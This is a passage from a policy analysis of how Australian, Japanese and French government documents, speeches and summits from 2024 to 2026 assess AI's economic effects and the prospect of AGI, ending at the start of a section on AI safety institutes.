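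The closest thing to a dated expectation is a forecast about jobs. The Australian Government relied on a 2025 study by Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency, which found that only 4 per cent of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation. According to the study, the most significant effects on employment were "not expected for at least a decade". The study was based on the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

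This makes the ten-year figure much less useful than it looks. The study estimates how an existing model would spread through the economy but leaves out better models, which could change the estimate most. The task lengths that METR measures, for example, rose from one hour to at least 16 hours between early 2025 and May 2026. Firms may still take years to reorganise work around AI, but the ten-year expectation that ministers repeated in 2026 did not allow for any progress since 2023. The ministers acknowledged that the effects on work were uncertain but did not mention this reason.

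The Productivity Commission's estimate from August 2025 implies similarly modest expectations of AI. The commission expected AI to raise labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over ten years, or 0.4 per cent a year, which is near the low end of the Canadian forecast. By the rough formula applied to Canada's figures, AI would have to save about 6 per cent of working hours, or two and a half hours of a forty-hour week, to produce this gain. The commission stressed that its estimate was very uncertain.

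Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, answered the government in an open letter, *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*. He accused it of ignoring the physical dangers of advanced AI and of moving far too slowly to keep up. "Ignoring" is too strong, given the institute and the work on synthetic biology, but the complaint about speed is fair. Sixteen months is long enough for a developer to release several generations of models, and the government used much of its answer to list programmes it had already announced.

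### Albanese's speech and the Office of AI

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave AI much more prominence in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) said that it was "not a question of 'if' or 'when' AI will transform our economy", because "we are past that", and that the remaining question was how.

This is a confident forecast that AI will matter a great deal to the economy, but a technology can transform an economy without coming close to human ability, as electricity did. Albanese also skipped the question of "when", so he gave no date for what he expected. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence, and he used the word "frontier" once, about attracting investment.

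His own examples suggest steady change. In his first full-time job after leaving school, at a bank branch, his target was to persuade 20 per cent of customers to switch from passbooks to a cash machine. He said nobody then could have imagined banking by phone, and that "wave after wave" of technology had since redefined work. In his account, AI is the next wave, and people still have jobs after it. He cited new official research showing high graduate employment and growing numbers of software jobs, and said Australia should use AI to help create good jobs rather than treat it as a threat to them.

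Less than four months after ministers told Parliament, in the response to the Senate committee, that the largest effects on jobs were at least ten years away, the prime minister said in his speech that the transformation was certain. Both statements can be right, since he may have meant a gradual transformation. He spoke of urgency and warned that AI would "run right over the top of us" if Australia stood still, but his concern was that foreign companies would write the rules and take the profits.

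The measures Albanese announced were consistent with that worry. He promised a set of Australian Standards for AI, mostly about data centres and copyright. Large new data centres would have to pay for their grid connections, limit their water use, and supply at least as much energy to the grid as they take from it. Companies would need artists' and journalists' consent before training AI on their work, and the artists would control the price. He planned to seek the state leaders' agreement in August and bring a bill to Parliament early in 2027.

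None of these standards would require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Albanese said that it was not the government's goal to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out on investment. He wanted rules flexible enough to deal with problems as they arise. That is sensible for problems that appear slowly and can be reversed by a government, but less reassuring for the catastrophic harms that his own officials named in 2024.

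Ministers were still open to some new AI law. In the March response they were working on voluntary principles for data centres, but by July they wanted mandatory ones. One explanation is that Australian officials have much more power over a data centre, which they can refuse a grid connection, than over a model trained in California. Albanese pointed out that AI needs land, energy and computing power, and that Australia can set terms before companies build.

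Yet Albanese opened the speech with a counterexample, Australia's ban on social media for children under 16. Australia had been told that it was too late and too hard, but he said that more than 20 countries had followed or were following. The companies affected were mostly foreign, and some of them also build AI models. If Australia can set an international standard for them on social media, it could try to do the same for model testing. Good Ancestors argued in 2024 that Australia should have the courage to let its rules shape companies' behaviour worldwide. The government's choice to regulate data centres first therefore seems to reflect its priorities as well as its limits.

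The most lasting change may be the Office of AI, which Albanese created in his own department, effective that day, to coordinate ministers' work and help design the standards. He compared this with earlier governments' approaches to civil aviation and genetics. He also mentioned national security and quoted that year's National Defence Strategy on AI's potential for disruption. An office close to the prime minister could respond faster than an industry department if AI improved suddenly. The tasks he gave the office did not include assessing how capable AI might become.

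## Japan's AI Promotion Act and AI Basic Plan

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, whereas the Canadian and Australian proposals for one did not become law. Japan's law is much lighter than either proposal, with 28 short articles and no penalties. According to the Cabinet Office's one-page summary, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, Japan needed the law because the country was behind in developing and using AI and many people were anxious about the technology.

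### Duties without penalties

The AI Promotion Act (in full, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology*, 2025) defines "artificial intelligence-related technology" in its second article as technology that artificially substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, together with the computer systems that use it (official translation, Japanese Law Translation). The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it covers both a program that sorts invoices and a future AGI. Legislators won't have to amend it if AI improves, but they also set no extra duties for the most capable models, whereas the EU did.

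Articles 4 to 8 set out responsibilities for the government, universities, businesses and citizens. The national government must plan and carry out measures to promote AI, and use it in its own offices. Universities should try to do research and spread the results, and citizens should try to understand AI better. Under Article 7, businesses that develop, sell or use AI should try to use it actively to become more efficient and start new industries, and they "must cooperate" with government measures.

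Article 7 is in practice the only article addressed to companies, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), but the firm warns companies against ignoring the law. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines, and it issued a set in December 2025. A company that disregarded them would not be breaking the Act, but it might struggle to justify its conduct to customers, or to a court after an accident.

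Article 16 comes closest to giving the government a power of investigation. It requires the government to follow AI trends at home and abroad, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. The government then gives companies guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures". The information could presumably include a public warning about a named product. But the article does not explicitly let officials enter a building, demand documents or order a company to withdraw a model.

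The Act also created the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and every other cabinet minister. The Headquarters drafts the national AI plan, which the Cabinet then adopts. It can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public bodies, and can ask anyone else for help when it finds this "particularly necessary".

### What ministers could do if AI suddenly improved

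If a foreign developer announced a system that could do most office work, the Act would let Japanese ministers respond quickly but give them little power over the developer.

| Step | Basis in the Act | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Study the system and its effects | Article 16 | No power to demand a company's documents |
| Ask the developer for information or a delay | Articles 7, 16 and 25 | No penalty for refusing |
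| Write new guidelines | Article 13 | Companies follow them voluntarily |
| Change the national AI plan | Article 18 | Directs ministries, not companies |
| Order an inspection, a halt or a fine | None | Needs another law |

The first four steps could begin within days, but a new law would take longer. In August 2024 the government set up the study group that prepared the Act, and most of the Act's duties took effect ten months later. Ministers could probably move faster in an emergency, but until a new law took effect, they would rely on the developer's goodwill or on regulators elsewhere, such as the EU's, for information.

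A supplementary article requires the government to review the Act in light of international trends and social and economic changes, but it does not set a date or specify a level of AI capability that would trigger a review. Together, this article and Article 16 provide for stronger monitoring than Canada's promise to keep its strategy up to date, because the law requires officials to look for changes and gives them a body to report to.

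### The Basic Plan of December 2025

The Cabinet adopted Japan's first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The Cabinet Office's draft, *人工知能基本計画（案）*, which ministers had considered four days earlier, has four aims: using AI, creating it, making it more trustworthy, and working alongside it.

The draft's first aim is its most urgent. Officials wrote that Japan had fallen behind even smaller economies in AI development and investment, and that the gap was becoming more obvious every year. They wanted almost all citizens to try AI, starting with civil servants.

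The second aim was for Japan to be able to build and run its own AI, including models suited to Japanese language and culture. They thought investors were starting to value specialised applications more than spending on general models, and that this gave a country with a broad industrial base a chance to catch up. They did not propose to outspend the American laboratories. They particularly emphasised "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines.

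To make AI trustworthy, the government planned to issue guidelines, research deepfakes and immediately double the staff of Japan's AI safety institute. The fourth aim covers retraining, legal liability and what officials called "human power" (人間力), which includes creativity, judgement and communication. It also includes the draft's most forward-looking item, a study of an economy in which AI agents trade with one another.

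The draft doesn't contain the abbreviation "AGI", the Japanese term for it (汎用人工知能), or any word for superintelligence. The same is true of the Japanese draft of the plan's 2026 revision, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）*. The closest match in the revised draft is a footnote that uses 汎用的 ("general-purpose") for off-the-shelf AI products that don't fit a particular workplace.

The first plan had no budget of its own. The only sum of money in the December draft is the initial funding of Britain's AI safety institute, which Japan wanted to use as a benchmark. Because AI was changing so fast, officials decided to revise the plan every year for the time being. Canada and Australia also promised to keep AI policy under review, but gave no timetable.

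### The revision of July 2026

The first revision took less than seven months. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had asked for it at the December meeting, when she told her AI minister, Kimi Onoda, to add investment targets and reforms by the following summer. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) attributes the review to rapid advances in AI and reports that officials had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when they highlighted cyberattacks. Takaichi set the deadline before the 2026 advances, so they can't explain it, but they probably influenced what officials wrote.

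The Cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the provisional English translation, describes AI as evolving from a tool "into an entity capable of undertaking decision-making and execution for organizations and society". It also says that "AI creating AI" has become possible. Officials were referring to the practical use of AI for writing software, a much smaller claim than automated AI research, which would be an early milestone on the way to AGI. They listed "AI creating AI" among AI's achievements, whereas von der Leyen soon described self-improving models as a danger.

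| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of AI | A technology that improves efficiency and may help with scientific discovery | An entity that can take decisions and carry them out |
| Risks | Errors, bias, crime, dependence, job losses, cyberattacks | The same kinds of risk, plus chains of failures, unclear responsibility and attacks that AI carries out by itself |
| AI Promotion Act | Use Article 16 to study problems such as deepfakes | Also keep reviewing the Act itself |
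| Investment | No total | ¥101.6 trillion, public and private, up to fiscal 2040 |

Neither draft names loss of human control over AI as a risk, though the second calls for building control functions into models and preparing for terrorists who use AI to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The English translation also makes the plan sound closer to the international debate than the Japanese original does. It uses "highly capable frontier AI" for 高性能AI, which means "high-performance AI". The plan doesn't define the term, but officials gave the arrival of such AI as a reason to review the Act "actively and constantly" (能動的かつ不断に). This is the plan's clearest link between what AI can do and what the law should require. One Asia Lawyers concludes that the present law is an interim step. That may be right, although officials named no capability that would lead to binding duties.

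### Money and productivity

The ¥101.6 trillion is the sum of three figures in a footnote to the July draft: ¥23.1 trillion for "vertical AI", ¥10.5 trillion for physical AI, and ¥68 trillion for semiconductors. Vertical AI systems are built for one field and combine its data, a model and an application. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026) lists drug development and police work among the fields chosen for support.

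These figures are assumptions about combined state and company investment, so they commit ministers to much less than a budget would. Spread evenly over fifteen years, they come to about ¥6.8 trillion a year. Japanese companies have invested ¥80–90 trillion a year at home for three decades, so the addition would be noticeable but not transformative.

The planned investment in vertical AI is only weak evidence that the government doesn't expect general models to do these jobs unaided soon. A minister who expected AGI by 2030 might hesitate to plan investment in drug-discovery software and police systems up to 2040. But companies can replace the model inside a vertical system when a better one comes out, and even an AGI would need a hospital's records and permission to use them.

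The growth forecast is more informative. Officials expected faster adoption of AI to add 0.2 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital). In a textbook growth model, companies respond to higher productivity by investing more, so annual growth in output per worker rises by about 0.3 percentage points (0.2 ÷ ⅔). This matches the low end of the Canadian government's forecast and is far below the 4.3 per cent a year I roughly calculated for AI that does most cognitive work everywhere.

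A day after the Cabinet adopted the plan, the government's AI policy office gave a much higher figure. Its lecture slides say that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could raise labour productivity by 1.3 per cent a year (Cabinet Office, 2026). The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the lecture covers more technologies and the plan's figure may count only the gain from adopting AI faster than expected. Even 1.3 per cent a year is less than a third of the rise in the AGI case.

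### Where AGI came up

The AI Strategy Council, an expert panel that the government set up in May 2023, began the work that led to the Act. That month it listed seven concerns, all of which people already had about the chatbots of 2023: leaks of confidential data, crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, misuse in schools, copyright and unemployment. A separate study group then submitted proposals for a law in February 2025, according to *AI新法を読み解く* (2025) by Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi. Ministers sent the bill to parliament later that month. They cited Japan's slow progress on AI and public anxiety about it, and neither reason depends on AGI.

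The term does appear in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), a discussion paper published in April to prepare for the 2026 revision. The paper includes unattributed opinions from members of several working groups. One member said that models would not soon become anything like AGI, and that the extremely rapid improvement of recent years would not continue. The member added that even an excellent model would need a lot of adaptation before it could solve an industry's particular problems.

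This is the most direct prediction about AGI in these Japanese documents, but it was one adviser's opinion, not government policy. Its second half looks less plausible now, since the best scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose steeply over the next five months. The point about adaptation doesn't depend on the prediction and may still be right. It is also the part the government adopted, since the July plan centres on vertical AI and describes progress as accelerating.

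Another member argued for haste, saying that debate about AGI and physical AI was moving at tremendous speed and that trying to tidy up companies' patchwork of old computer systems would be like stepping into a swamp.

The working group on human skills went further without using the term. Its interim summary mentions the "singularity", the point at which AI is supposed to surpass human intellect, but only to contrast it with the group's ideal of many different people contributing in different ways. The summary also says that people will need to feel that their lives have worth when AI produces work far beyond any individual's abilities. Officials kept part of this idea in a footnote to the July draft, which lists a "sense of self-worth" among the components of human agency, but they left out the reason for it.

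The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's main ruling party, was less cautious. Its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) opens with AI's shift "from a mere tool to an actor that carries out tasks", which closely resembles the wording the Cabinet adopted a few months later. It then quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, telling party members that this was only the prologue to an enormous change in human society. Legg has for years put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50 per cent, but the quoted remark gives no date.

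Two other documents mention AGI briefly, at most as a possibility. Watanabe's slides *AIの現状と課題* (2025), which include his personal views, list "AGI/ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) as a current trend alongside agents and physical AI. The education and science ministry, MEXT (2026), included "AGI theory" in a list of AI research topics, along with brain-inspired AI and methods for understanding how models work.

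In 2026, AGI appeared in party papers, research lists and advisers' comments, but not in the plan that went to the Cabinet. Bargaining between ministries could explain the omission, as it could for Canada's strategy.

### Low expectations or a shortage of workers

The government's own reasons are enough to explain Japan's light rules, whether or not ministers expect AGI soon. The rules could also mean that ministers don't expect it soon, and the modest growth forecast, the long investment horizon and the adviser's prediction all fit this explanation.

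The most important is the shortage of workers. According to the lecture by the AI policy office, the working-age population outside Tokyo has fallen by about 15 million, or a fifth, in thirty years. Real wages rose by about 3 per cent in the same period, compared with about 50 per cent in the United States. The office also cites an estimate by Mizuho, a Japanese financial group, that AI, robots and self-driving vehicles could cut working hours by 17.2 per cent, equal to the work of about 12 million people. Japanese officials present this reduction as a remedy for the shortage.

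The Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026) makes a similar argument about government, that Japan cannot avoid using AI if it is to maintain public services with fewer people. This reasoning would apply even more strongly to AGI, because a country short of workers has more to gain from machines that can do most work. A minister who expected AGI in 2030 might therefore want light rules too, at least if they worried more about falling behind than about losing control.

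In the 2026 revision, the government began to describe AI as able to decide and act, but it kept the Act unchanged and promised to review it. If low expectations were the main reason for light rules, it should have wanted stricter ones at that point. This suggests that the worker shortage and the fear of falling behind are better explanations. The evidence is weak, because seven months is a short time to prepare a law and the review may still lead to binding duties.

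Some Japanese advisers want such duties. One working group member argued that companies large or influential enough to be part of society's basic infrastructure should have special responsibilities across all sectors. Another supported the government's approach of trying things first and improving them later, but wanted more caution where AI could threaten life, health or human rights. The LDP also called for firmer supervision, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation*.

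The best argument for the current approach is that Japan's immediate problem is too little use of AI. Watanabe lists Japanese caution among the causes of the country's slow AI development, along with a lack of investment, skilled people and training data. Penalties could make cautious companies even slower to adopt AI. Japanese ministries have long relied on informal guidance, which domestic companies tend to follow because they will need the same ministry's goodwill later. That gives the duty to cooperate more force than its wording alone would, but mainly over Japanese companies. The most capable models come from American developers, who have less reason to follow the ministries' advice.

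## France's AI Commission, parliamentary report and national strategy

France's Artificial Intelligence Commission, an expert panel the government appointed in September 2023, dealt with the danger of human extinction in one sentence of its report, *Our AI* (2024). It wrote that, contrary to "horror scenarios", "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". Few people who worry about extinction think the chatbots of early 2024 could cause it, and the Commission left open what later systems might do.

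The English summary of the panel's report doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, but the panel expected rapid advances "in the months and years to come", with models gradually learning to reason and to understand the physical world. The prediction about reasoning came true six months later, when OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The panel also advised readers not to overestimate AI in the short run or underestimate it in the long run, though this advice is probably too general to be proved wrong.

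The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, then chair of the board of the École normale supérieure, led the panel. They gave President Emmanuel Macron their report on 13 March 2024, according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*. Other members included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral. Mensch told The New York Times in April 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it.

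Von der Leyen's three chief executives gained from optimism about AI, whereas LeCun's and Mensch's employers had some interest in playing down its dangers. Both companies published models for anyone to download, and strict rules on catastrophic risk would have made that harder. The panel recommended supporting open development. But it also included a trade unionist and a law professor, so there is no strong reason to think two people from industry dictated the result.

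### A forecast based on electricity and computers

The AI Commission estimated that automation could double France's annual economic growth and leave GDP €250–420 billion higher after ten years. Aghion and Simon Bunel, one of the panel's rapporteurs, set out what appears to be the same method in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). They compared AI with two earlier technologies. They credited electricity with raising productivity growth in Europe by about 1.3 percentage points a year from the 1920s, and computers with raising it in the United States by about 0.8 points from the 1990s. If AI had an effect in that range for ten years, French output would be higher by

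1.008¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 8.3 per cent to 1.013¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 13.8 per cent.

French GDP was about €2.8 trillion in 2023. If it grew by a little under 1 per cent a year, it would reach about €3.05 trillion in 2033. At that level, 8.3 per cent of GDP would be about €250 billion and 13.8 per cent would be about €420 billion.

This calculation assumes that AI will matter about as much as electricity or computers did, whatever AI turns out to be able to do. People still did most of the work after both of those technologies spread. Under the rough formula applied to Canada's forecast, AI would have to save 11 to 18 per cent of working hours, or four to six hours of France's 35-hour week, to produce the panel's figures. The 41 per cent rise in the Canadian calculation, for AI that does most cognitive work everywhere, would be worth about €1.25 trillion in France, three times the panel's upper figure.

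The panel expected the extra growth to stop once every firm had adopted AI. This makes sense if AI stays roughly as capable as it was when firms adopted it, but a much better generation of models would start the process again. The panel also thought AI might permanently raise the growth rate by speeding up innovation, but it called this effect uncertain and gave no figure.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which Aghion wrote with two American economists, sets out the conditions under which AI that produces new ideas could make growth accelerate without limit. It also explains what might prevent this. If an economy needs every kind of task, the tasks that machines can't do will limit growth, however cheap the automated ones become. The panel's forecast was therefore modest even though Aghion, its co-chair, had already considered AGI. He may have thought AGI unlikely, or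 thought that the remaining human tasks would limit its effects.

The panel expected AI to change most jobs and eliminate some, but to have a generally favourable effect on employment. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (2025), by Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, later supported this view, finding that French firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 increased their staff. Those firms may have grown at their competitors' expense, and the AI they used predates ChatGPT. Like the Australian study based on GPT-4, the paper is useful evidence about older systems but much weaker evidence about a system that could do most office work.

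The panel's 25 recommendations would have cost €5 billion a year in public money for five years, or 0.3 per cent of public spending. They included training for the whole population, a €10 billion investment fund, more computing power and fewer administrative constraints on researchers. All of these would be worth considering even if AI improved slowly. The panel also proposed a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and their audits, which was more than most governments were asking for in 2024.

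The panel, which could only make recommendations, wanted the government to review its measures every year, or twice a year if innovation stayed fast. That is a tighter schedule than Canada or Japan has adopted. The panel also asked for a new strategy by mid-2024, but Macron did not announce one until February 2025.

### AGI in the parliamentary report

Aghion and Bouverot presented their conclusions on 26 March 2024 to OPECST, the French parliamentary office in which members of both chambers study science and technology (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). That November, OPECST published its own report, *ChatGPT, et après* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), which discusses AGI much more fully than any of the Canadian, Australian or Japanese government documents.

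The three rapporteurs defined AGI as a system able to perform any human cognitive task, much as the first International AI Safety Report did. They used "singularity" to mean machines surpassing people in everything.

Their estimates of when AGI might arrive are hard to reconcile. They wrote that AGI was not a realistic prospect in the short term but was possible in the medium or long term, if it ever came. They then wrote that no rational analysis justified predicting it in the short or medium term. On the next page, they called it "fairly probable" if scaling laws hold, and two pages later "possible but not at all certain". On the most charitable reading, they thought AGI was likely if past trends continued but doubted that the trends would.

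Scaling laws describe how models improve with more computing and data. In a 2020 study, OpenAI researchers found that training with ten times as much computing reduced a model's error in predicting text by about 11 per cent, and that this held over a very wide range. Sabatou and colleagues described the laws more loosely, as a mechanical link between more computing and better performance. The difference matters because nobody has a formula for predicting, from a model's error, whether it can do a lawyer's job.

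The rapporteurs heard opposing views on AGI. Siméon Campos, who founded the French non-profit SaferAI, showed them a projection of the computing power for future models up to 2032. Gérard Berry, a computer scientist, compared AGI to the perfect storage of electricity, which people keep promising and never achieve. His comparison is a fair warning about hype, but it doesn't identify anything that machines will be unable to do.

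Some of the parliamentary report's evidence for AI's abilities was also weak. The rapporteurs wrote that a 2024 version of GPT-4 had reached the level of a research mathematician, based on a remark by Dan Hendrycks that the model was basically as good at mathematics as he was. Hendrycks is a machine-learning researcher, and MATH, the test he created, consists of school competition problems.

The rapporteurs based their case for a plateau partly on press reports from that month. The Information had reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, would improve on its predecessor much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. That seems to have been true of Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. But it did not reflect progress in AI as a whole, because developers were already getting large gains by training models to reason. FrontierMath scores, for instance, later rose steeply. The slowdown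 the rapporteurs described did not last, though their doubts about AGI could still prove correct.

They were calmer still about extinction. They argued that the singularity is less likely than AGI, and that an existential risk arising from the singularity is less likely again. This is sound logic, since an event that requires two others can't be more probable than either. But it doesn't make the risk small. If AGI had a 50 per cent chance, the singularity a 50 per cent chance given AGI, and disaster a 10 per cent chance given both, the result would be

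0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5 per cent,

which no government would accept for a power station. The argument also doesn't cover people who use AI to build weapons, which requires no singularity.

The rapporteurs wrote that specialists were themselves worried, which justified examining their arguments. They then devoted much of the discussion to who funds the worried researchers and to links with transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. They also defined "techno-pessimists" as people who consider existential risk certain, a definition few of the researchers they named would accept. In the minutes of the November meeting, OPECST described their approach with Marie Curie's line that nothing is to be feared and everything is to be understood.

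### LeCun and language models

LeCun is the best-known French sceptic about language models. These models write an answer one word fragment at a time. LeCun has argued that if each fragment has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then the chance that an answer of *n* fragments is right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each fragment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 fragments would be right about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 fragments almost never. The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that models can't recover from mistakes. Newer models check their own work and often correct it, which helps explain how they can complete tasks that take skilled people many hours.

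LeCun also argues that text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and moving. He wants AI to have a "world model", an internal picture of how things behave, so that it can predict the results of its actions. High scores in mathematics don't answer this objection, because it is mainly about the physical world. He doesn't deny that machines will match people one day, but he thinks developers need a different design to get there, so his view doesn't give politicians a reason to ignore AGI.

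His influence on French officials is visible but hard to measure. He sat on the AI Commission, and Sabatou and colleagues cited him, Gary Marcus and Oren Etzioni as having warned of a "wall". His departure from Meta, which became public in November 2025, drew more attention to world models. Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank, used his departure to introduce its explanation of how world models differ from language models.

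A little over a year after adopting its report, the parliamentary office held a hearing on where AI was going. According to OPECST's minutes, a senator said that some developments had arrived faster than the office had imagined, and asked how world models would overtake, or even replace, large language models. The senator was assuming that they would, which is LeCun's position. This assumption is a little odd, since the senator had just acknowledged that progress, most of it in language models, had been surprisingly fast.

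### Three phases since 2018

The national strategy has had three phases, according to the Cour des comptes (2025), France's court of auditors.

| Phase | Main aim | What the aim takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | Strengthen AI research | France can compete in the science |
| Announced in late 2021, mostly carried out from 2023 | Spread AI through the economy | Firms will benefit from AI tools |
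| Announced in February 2025 | Spread AI through the whole of society | AI will disrupt daily life, and people will need help to adapt |

None of these aims requires AGI, and a government could pursue all three whether it expected slow or fast progress. The third comes closest to an expectation of major change. In the French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), ministers compared the phases to a rocket launch, from ignition to orbit. They called technological dominance "the new mother of battles" and wanted to stop AI's upheavals from creating a new digital divide. Their language about rivalry with other countries is dramatic, but their remedy for the upheavals is to help people use AI.

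In *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), auditors at the Cour des comptes found that the strategy's first phase had started a public policy on AI but covered only some of the issues that Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, had raised in his 2018 report. They were more positive about research and higher education, where France's position kept improving despite several limits. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the AI minister, Valentin contrasted these findings with the government's claim that France is a leading AI power. Auditors judge a policy mainly by its results, so their findings can't show whether the strategy's aims would suit a world with much stronger AI.

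*Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI"), the French government's 2025 plan for businesses, addresses many firms' uncertainty about what AI could do for them and where to begin, a problem Canada also found a year later. Ministers planned a network of "AI ambassadors" to show them, which implies that they saw AI as a useful technology that needs explaining.

### The Paris summit of February 2025

Macron announced the third phase at the AI Action Summit, which France hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit followed meetings at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024, as the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. Britain had called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit. The French organisers, with Bouverot as Macron's special envoy, included safety under "trust", one of five themes alongside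 AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, and international governance.

Much of the attention in Paris went to investment. Macron promoted €109 billion in planned spending, most of it private, and von der Leyen announced the EU's gigafactory fund. Governments, foundations and companies also launched Current AI, an international fund for public-interest AI, with $400 million to start. The AI Commission had proposed a larger fund of this kind, with €500 million a year.

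The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) called the rapid development of AI "a major paradigm shift". Its priorities were access for poorer countries, trustworthy AI, innovation, good jobs, sustainability and cooperation. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety but did not repeat the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm or mention loss of control or AGI. The statement covered only civilian uses of AI.

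The organisers must have known about these risks. Governments had commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, and its first edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris meeting. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that the text was already circulating among EU governments on 7 February, so the leaders did not settle the wording at the meeting.

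The organisers defended the new agenda by arguing that AI was already affecting jobs, culture and energy use, and that a few countries had led the debate while most had little say. This is a reasonable case for adding subjects, but it doesn't explain why the statement dropped catastrophic risks, which could have been a seventh priority alongside its six. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity. He expected AI systems comparable to a country of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He had an interest in being believed, but he complained that the leaders had no plan for such systems, and the statement did not contain one.

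Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union signed the statement, according to Business Standard (2025). The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. In his speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement didn't adequately address national security.

Summit statements are poor evidence of what any one government expects, because the host largely sets the agenda and the others sign what they find acceptable. All five governments covered here signed both the Bletchley and the Paris texts, fifteen months apart, and it seems unlikely that they came to believe in catastrophic harm and then stopped believing in it so quickly. When Clara Chappaz, the French AI minister, discussed the summit with members of the Assemblée nationale, one asked her about foreign interference and destabilisation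 through digital technology, concerns that don't depend on any future model.

### France's G7 presidency in 2026

An order from the American government changed the French debate more than any forecast did. On 12 June 2026, three days before France hosted the G7 leaders at Evian, the United States ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company had to take them offline, according to Médias24's *Sam Altman (OpenAI) au G7*. Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister, compared Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Édouard Philippe, also a former prime minister, said that France controlled neither the models nor the computing power. Médias24's *L'IA au menu du G7 avant un dîner Trump-Macron* also reports that France's domestic intelligence service would replace the American data company Palantir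 with a French supplier.

These reactions show that French politicians regarded the best models as essential, much as Philippe did when he compared AI with electricity, but not that anyone expected AGI. Losing access to an essential technology would be an emergency for a country whether or not that technology had general intelligence.

The G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). This monitoring provision is more specific than anything in the Paris statement. Boursorama's *Les dirigeants du G7 s'engagent à renforcer leur coopération en matière d'IA* reports that the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let approved countries or companies use restricted American models to improve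 their cyber defences.

The G7 Research Group (2026), which tracks the promises made at the summits, found that digital commitments were more substantial than in 2025 but made up a smaller share of the total, which had been 47 per cent that year. It also noted that the heads of several AI companies attended a working session for the first time. One of them, Sam Altman, asked for an international forum to agree on standards for testing models and to provide impartial analysis of their capabilities and risks. His proposal resembles the World AI Organization that France's AI Commission proposed in 2024, except that the Commission wanted binding standards.

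Macron, who had put investment at the centre of the Paris summit, now called regulation imperative, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* adds that he wanted a group of democracies to agree on common standards by September, and French models to catch up with the leading models within six to twelve months. He also continued to seek investors. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch built on other people's billions*, pointed to the Japanese company SoftBank's plan to spend up to €75 billion on French data centres.

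A month later, three state inspectorates published a report on AI in the French civil service. IGF, IGAS and IGA (2026) found gains in programming and document management, but only after staff had spent time learning and adjusting. They also cited a 2025 survey in which 40 per cent of local government staff were using AI tools without telling their employers.

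## What the AI safety institutes were set up to test

When Sam Altman asked the G7 leaders in June 2026 for an international forum on testing AI models, all five governments already had a body for testing them, although Australia's had only just opened. Ministers and officials chose which risks these bodies should look for, and those choices are some evidence of what they expect from AI. A government that pays people to check whether AI could escape human control takes that prospect more seriously than one that only has them check chatbots for bias.

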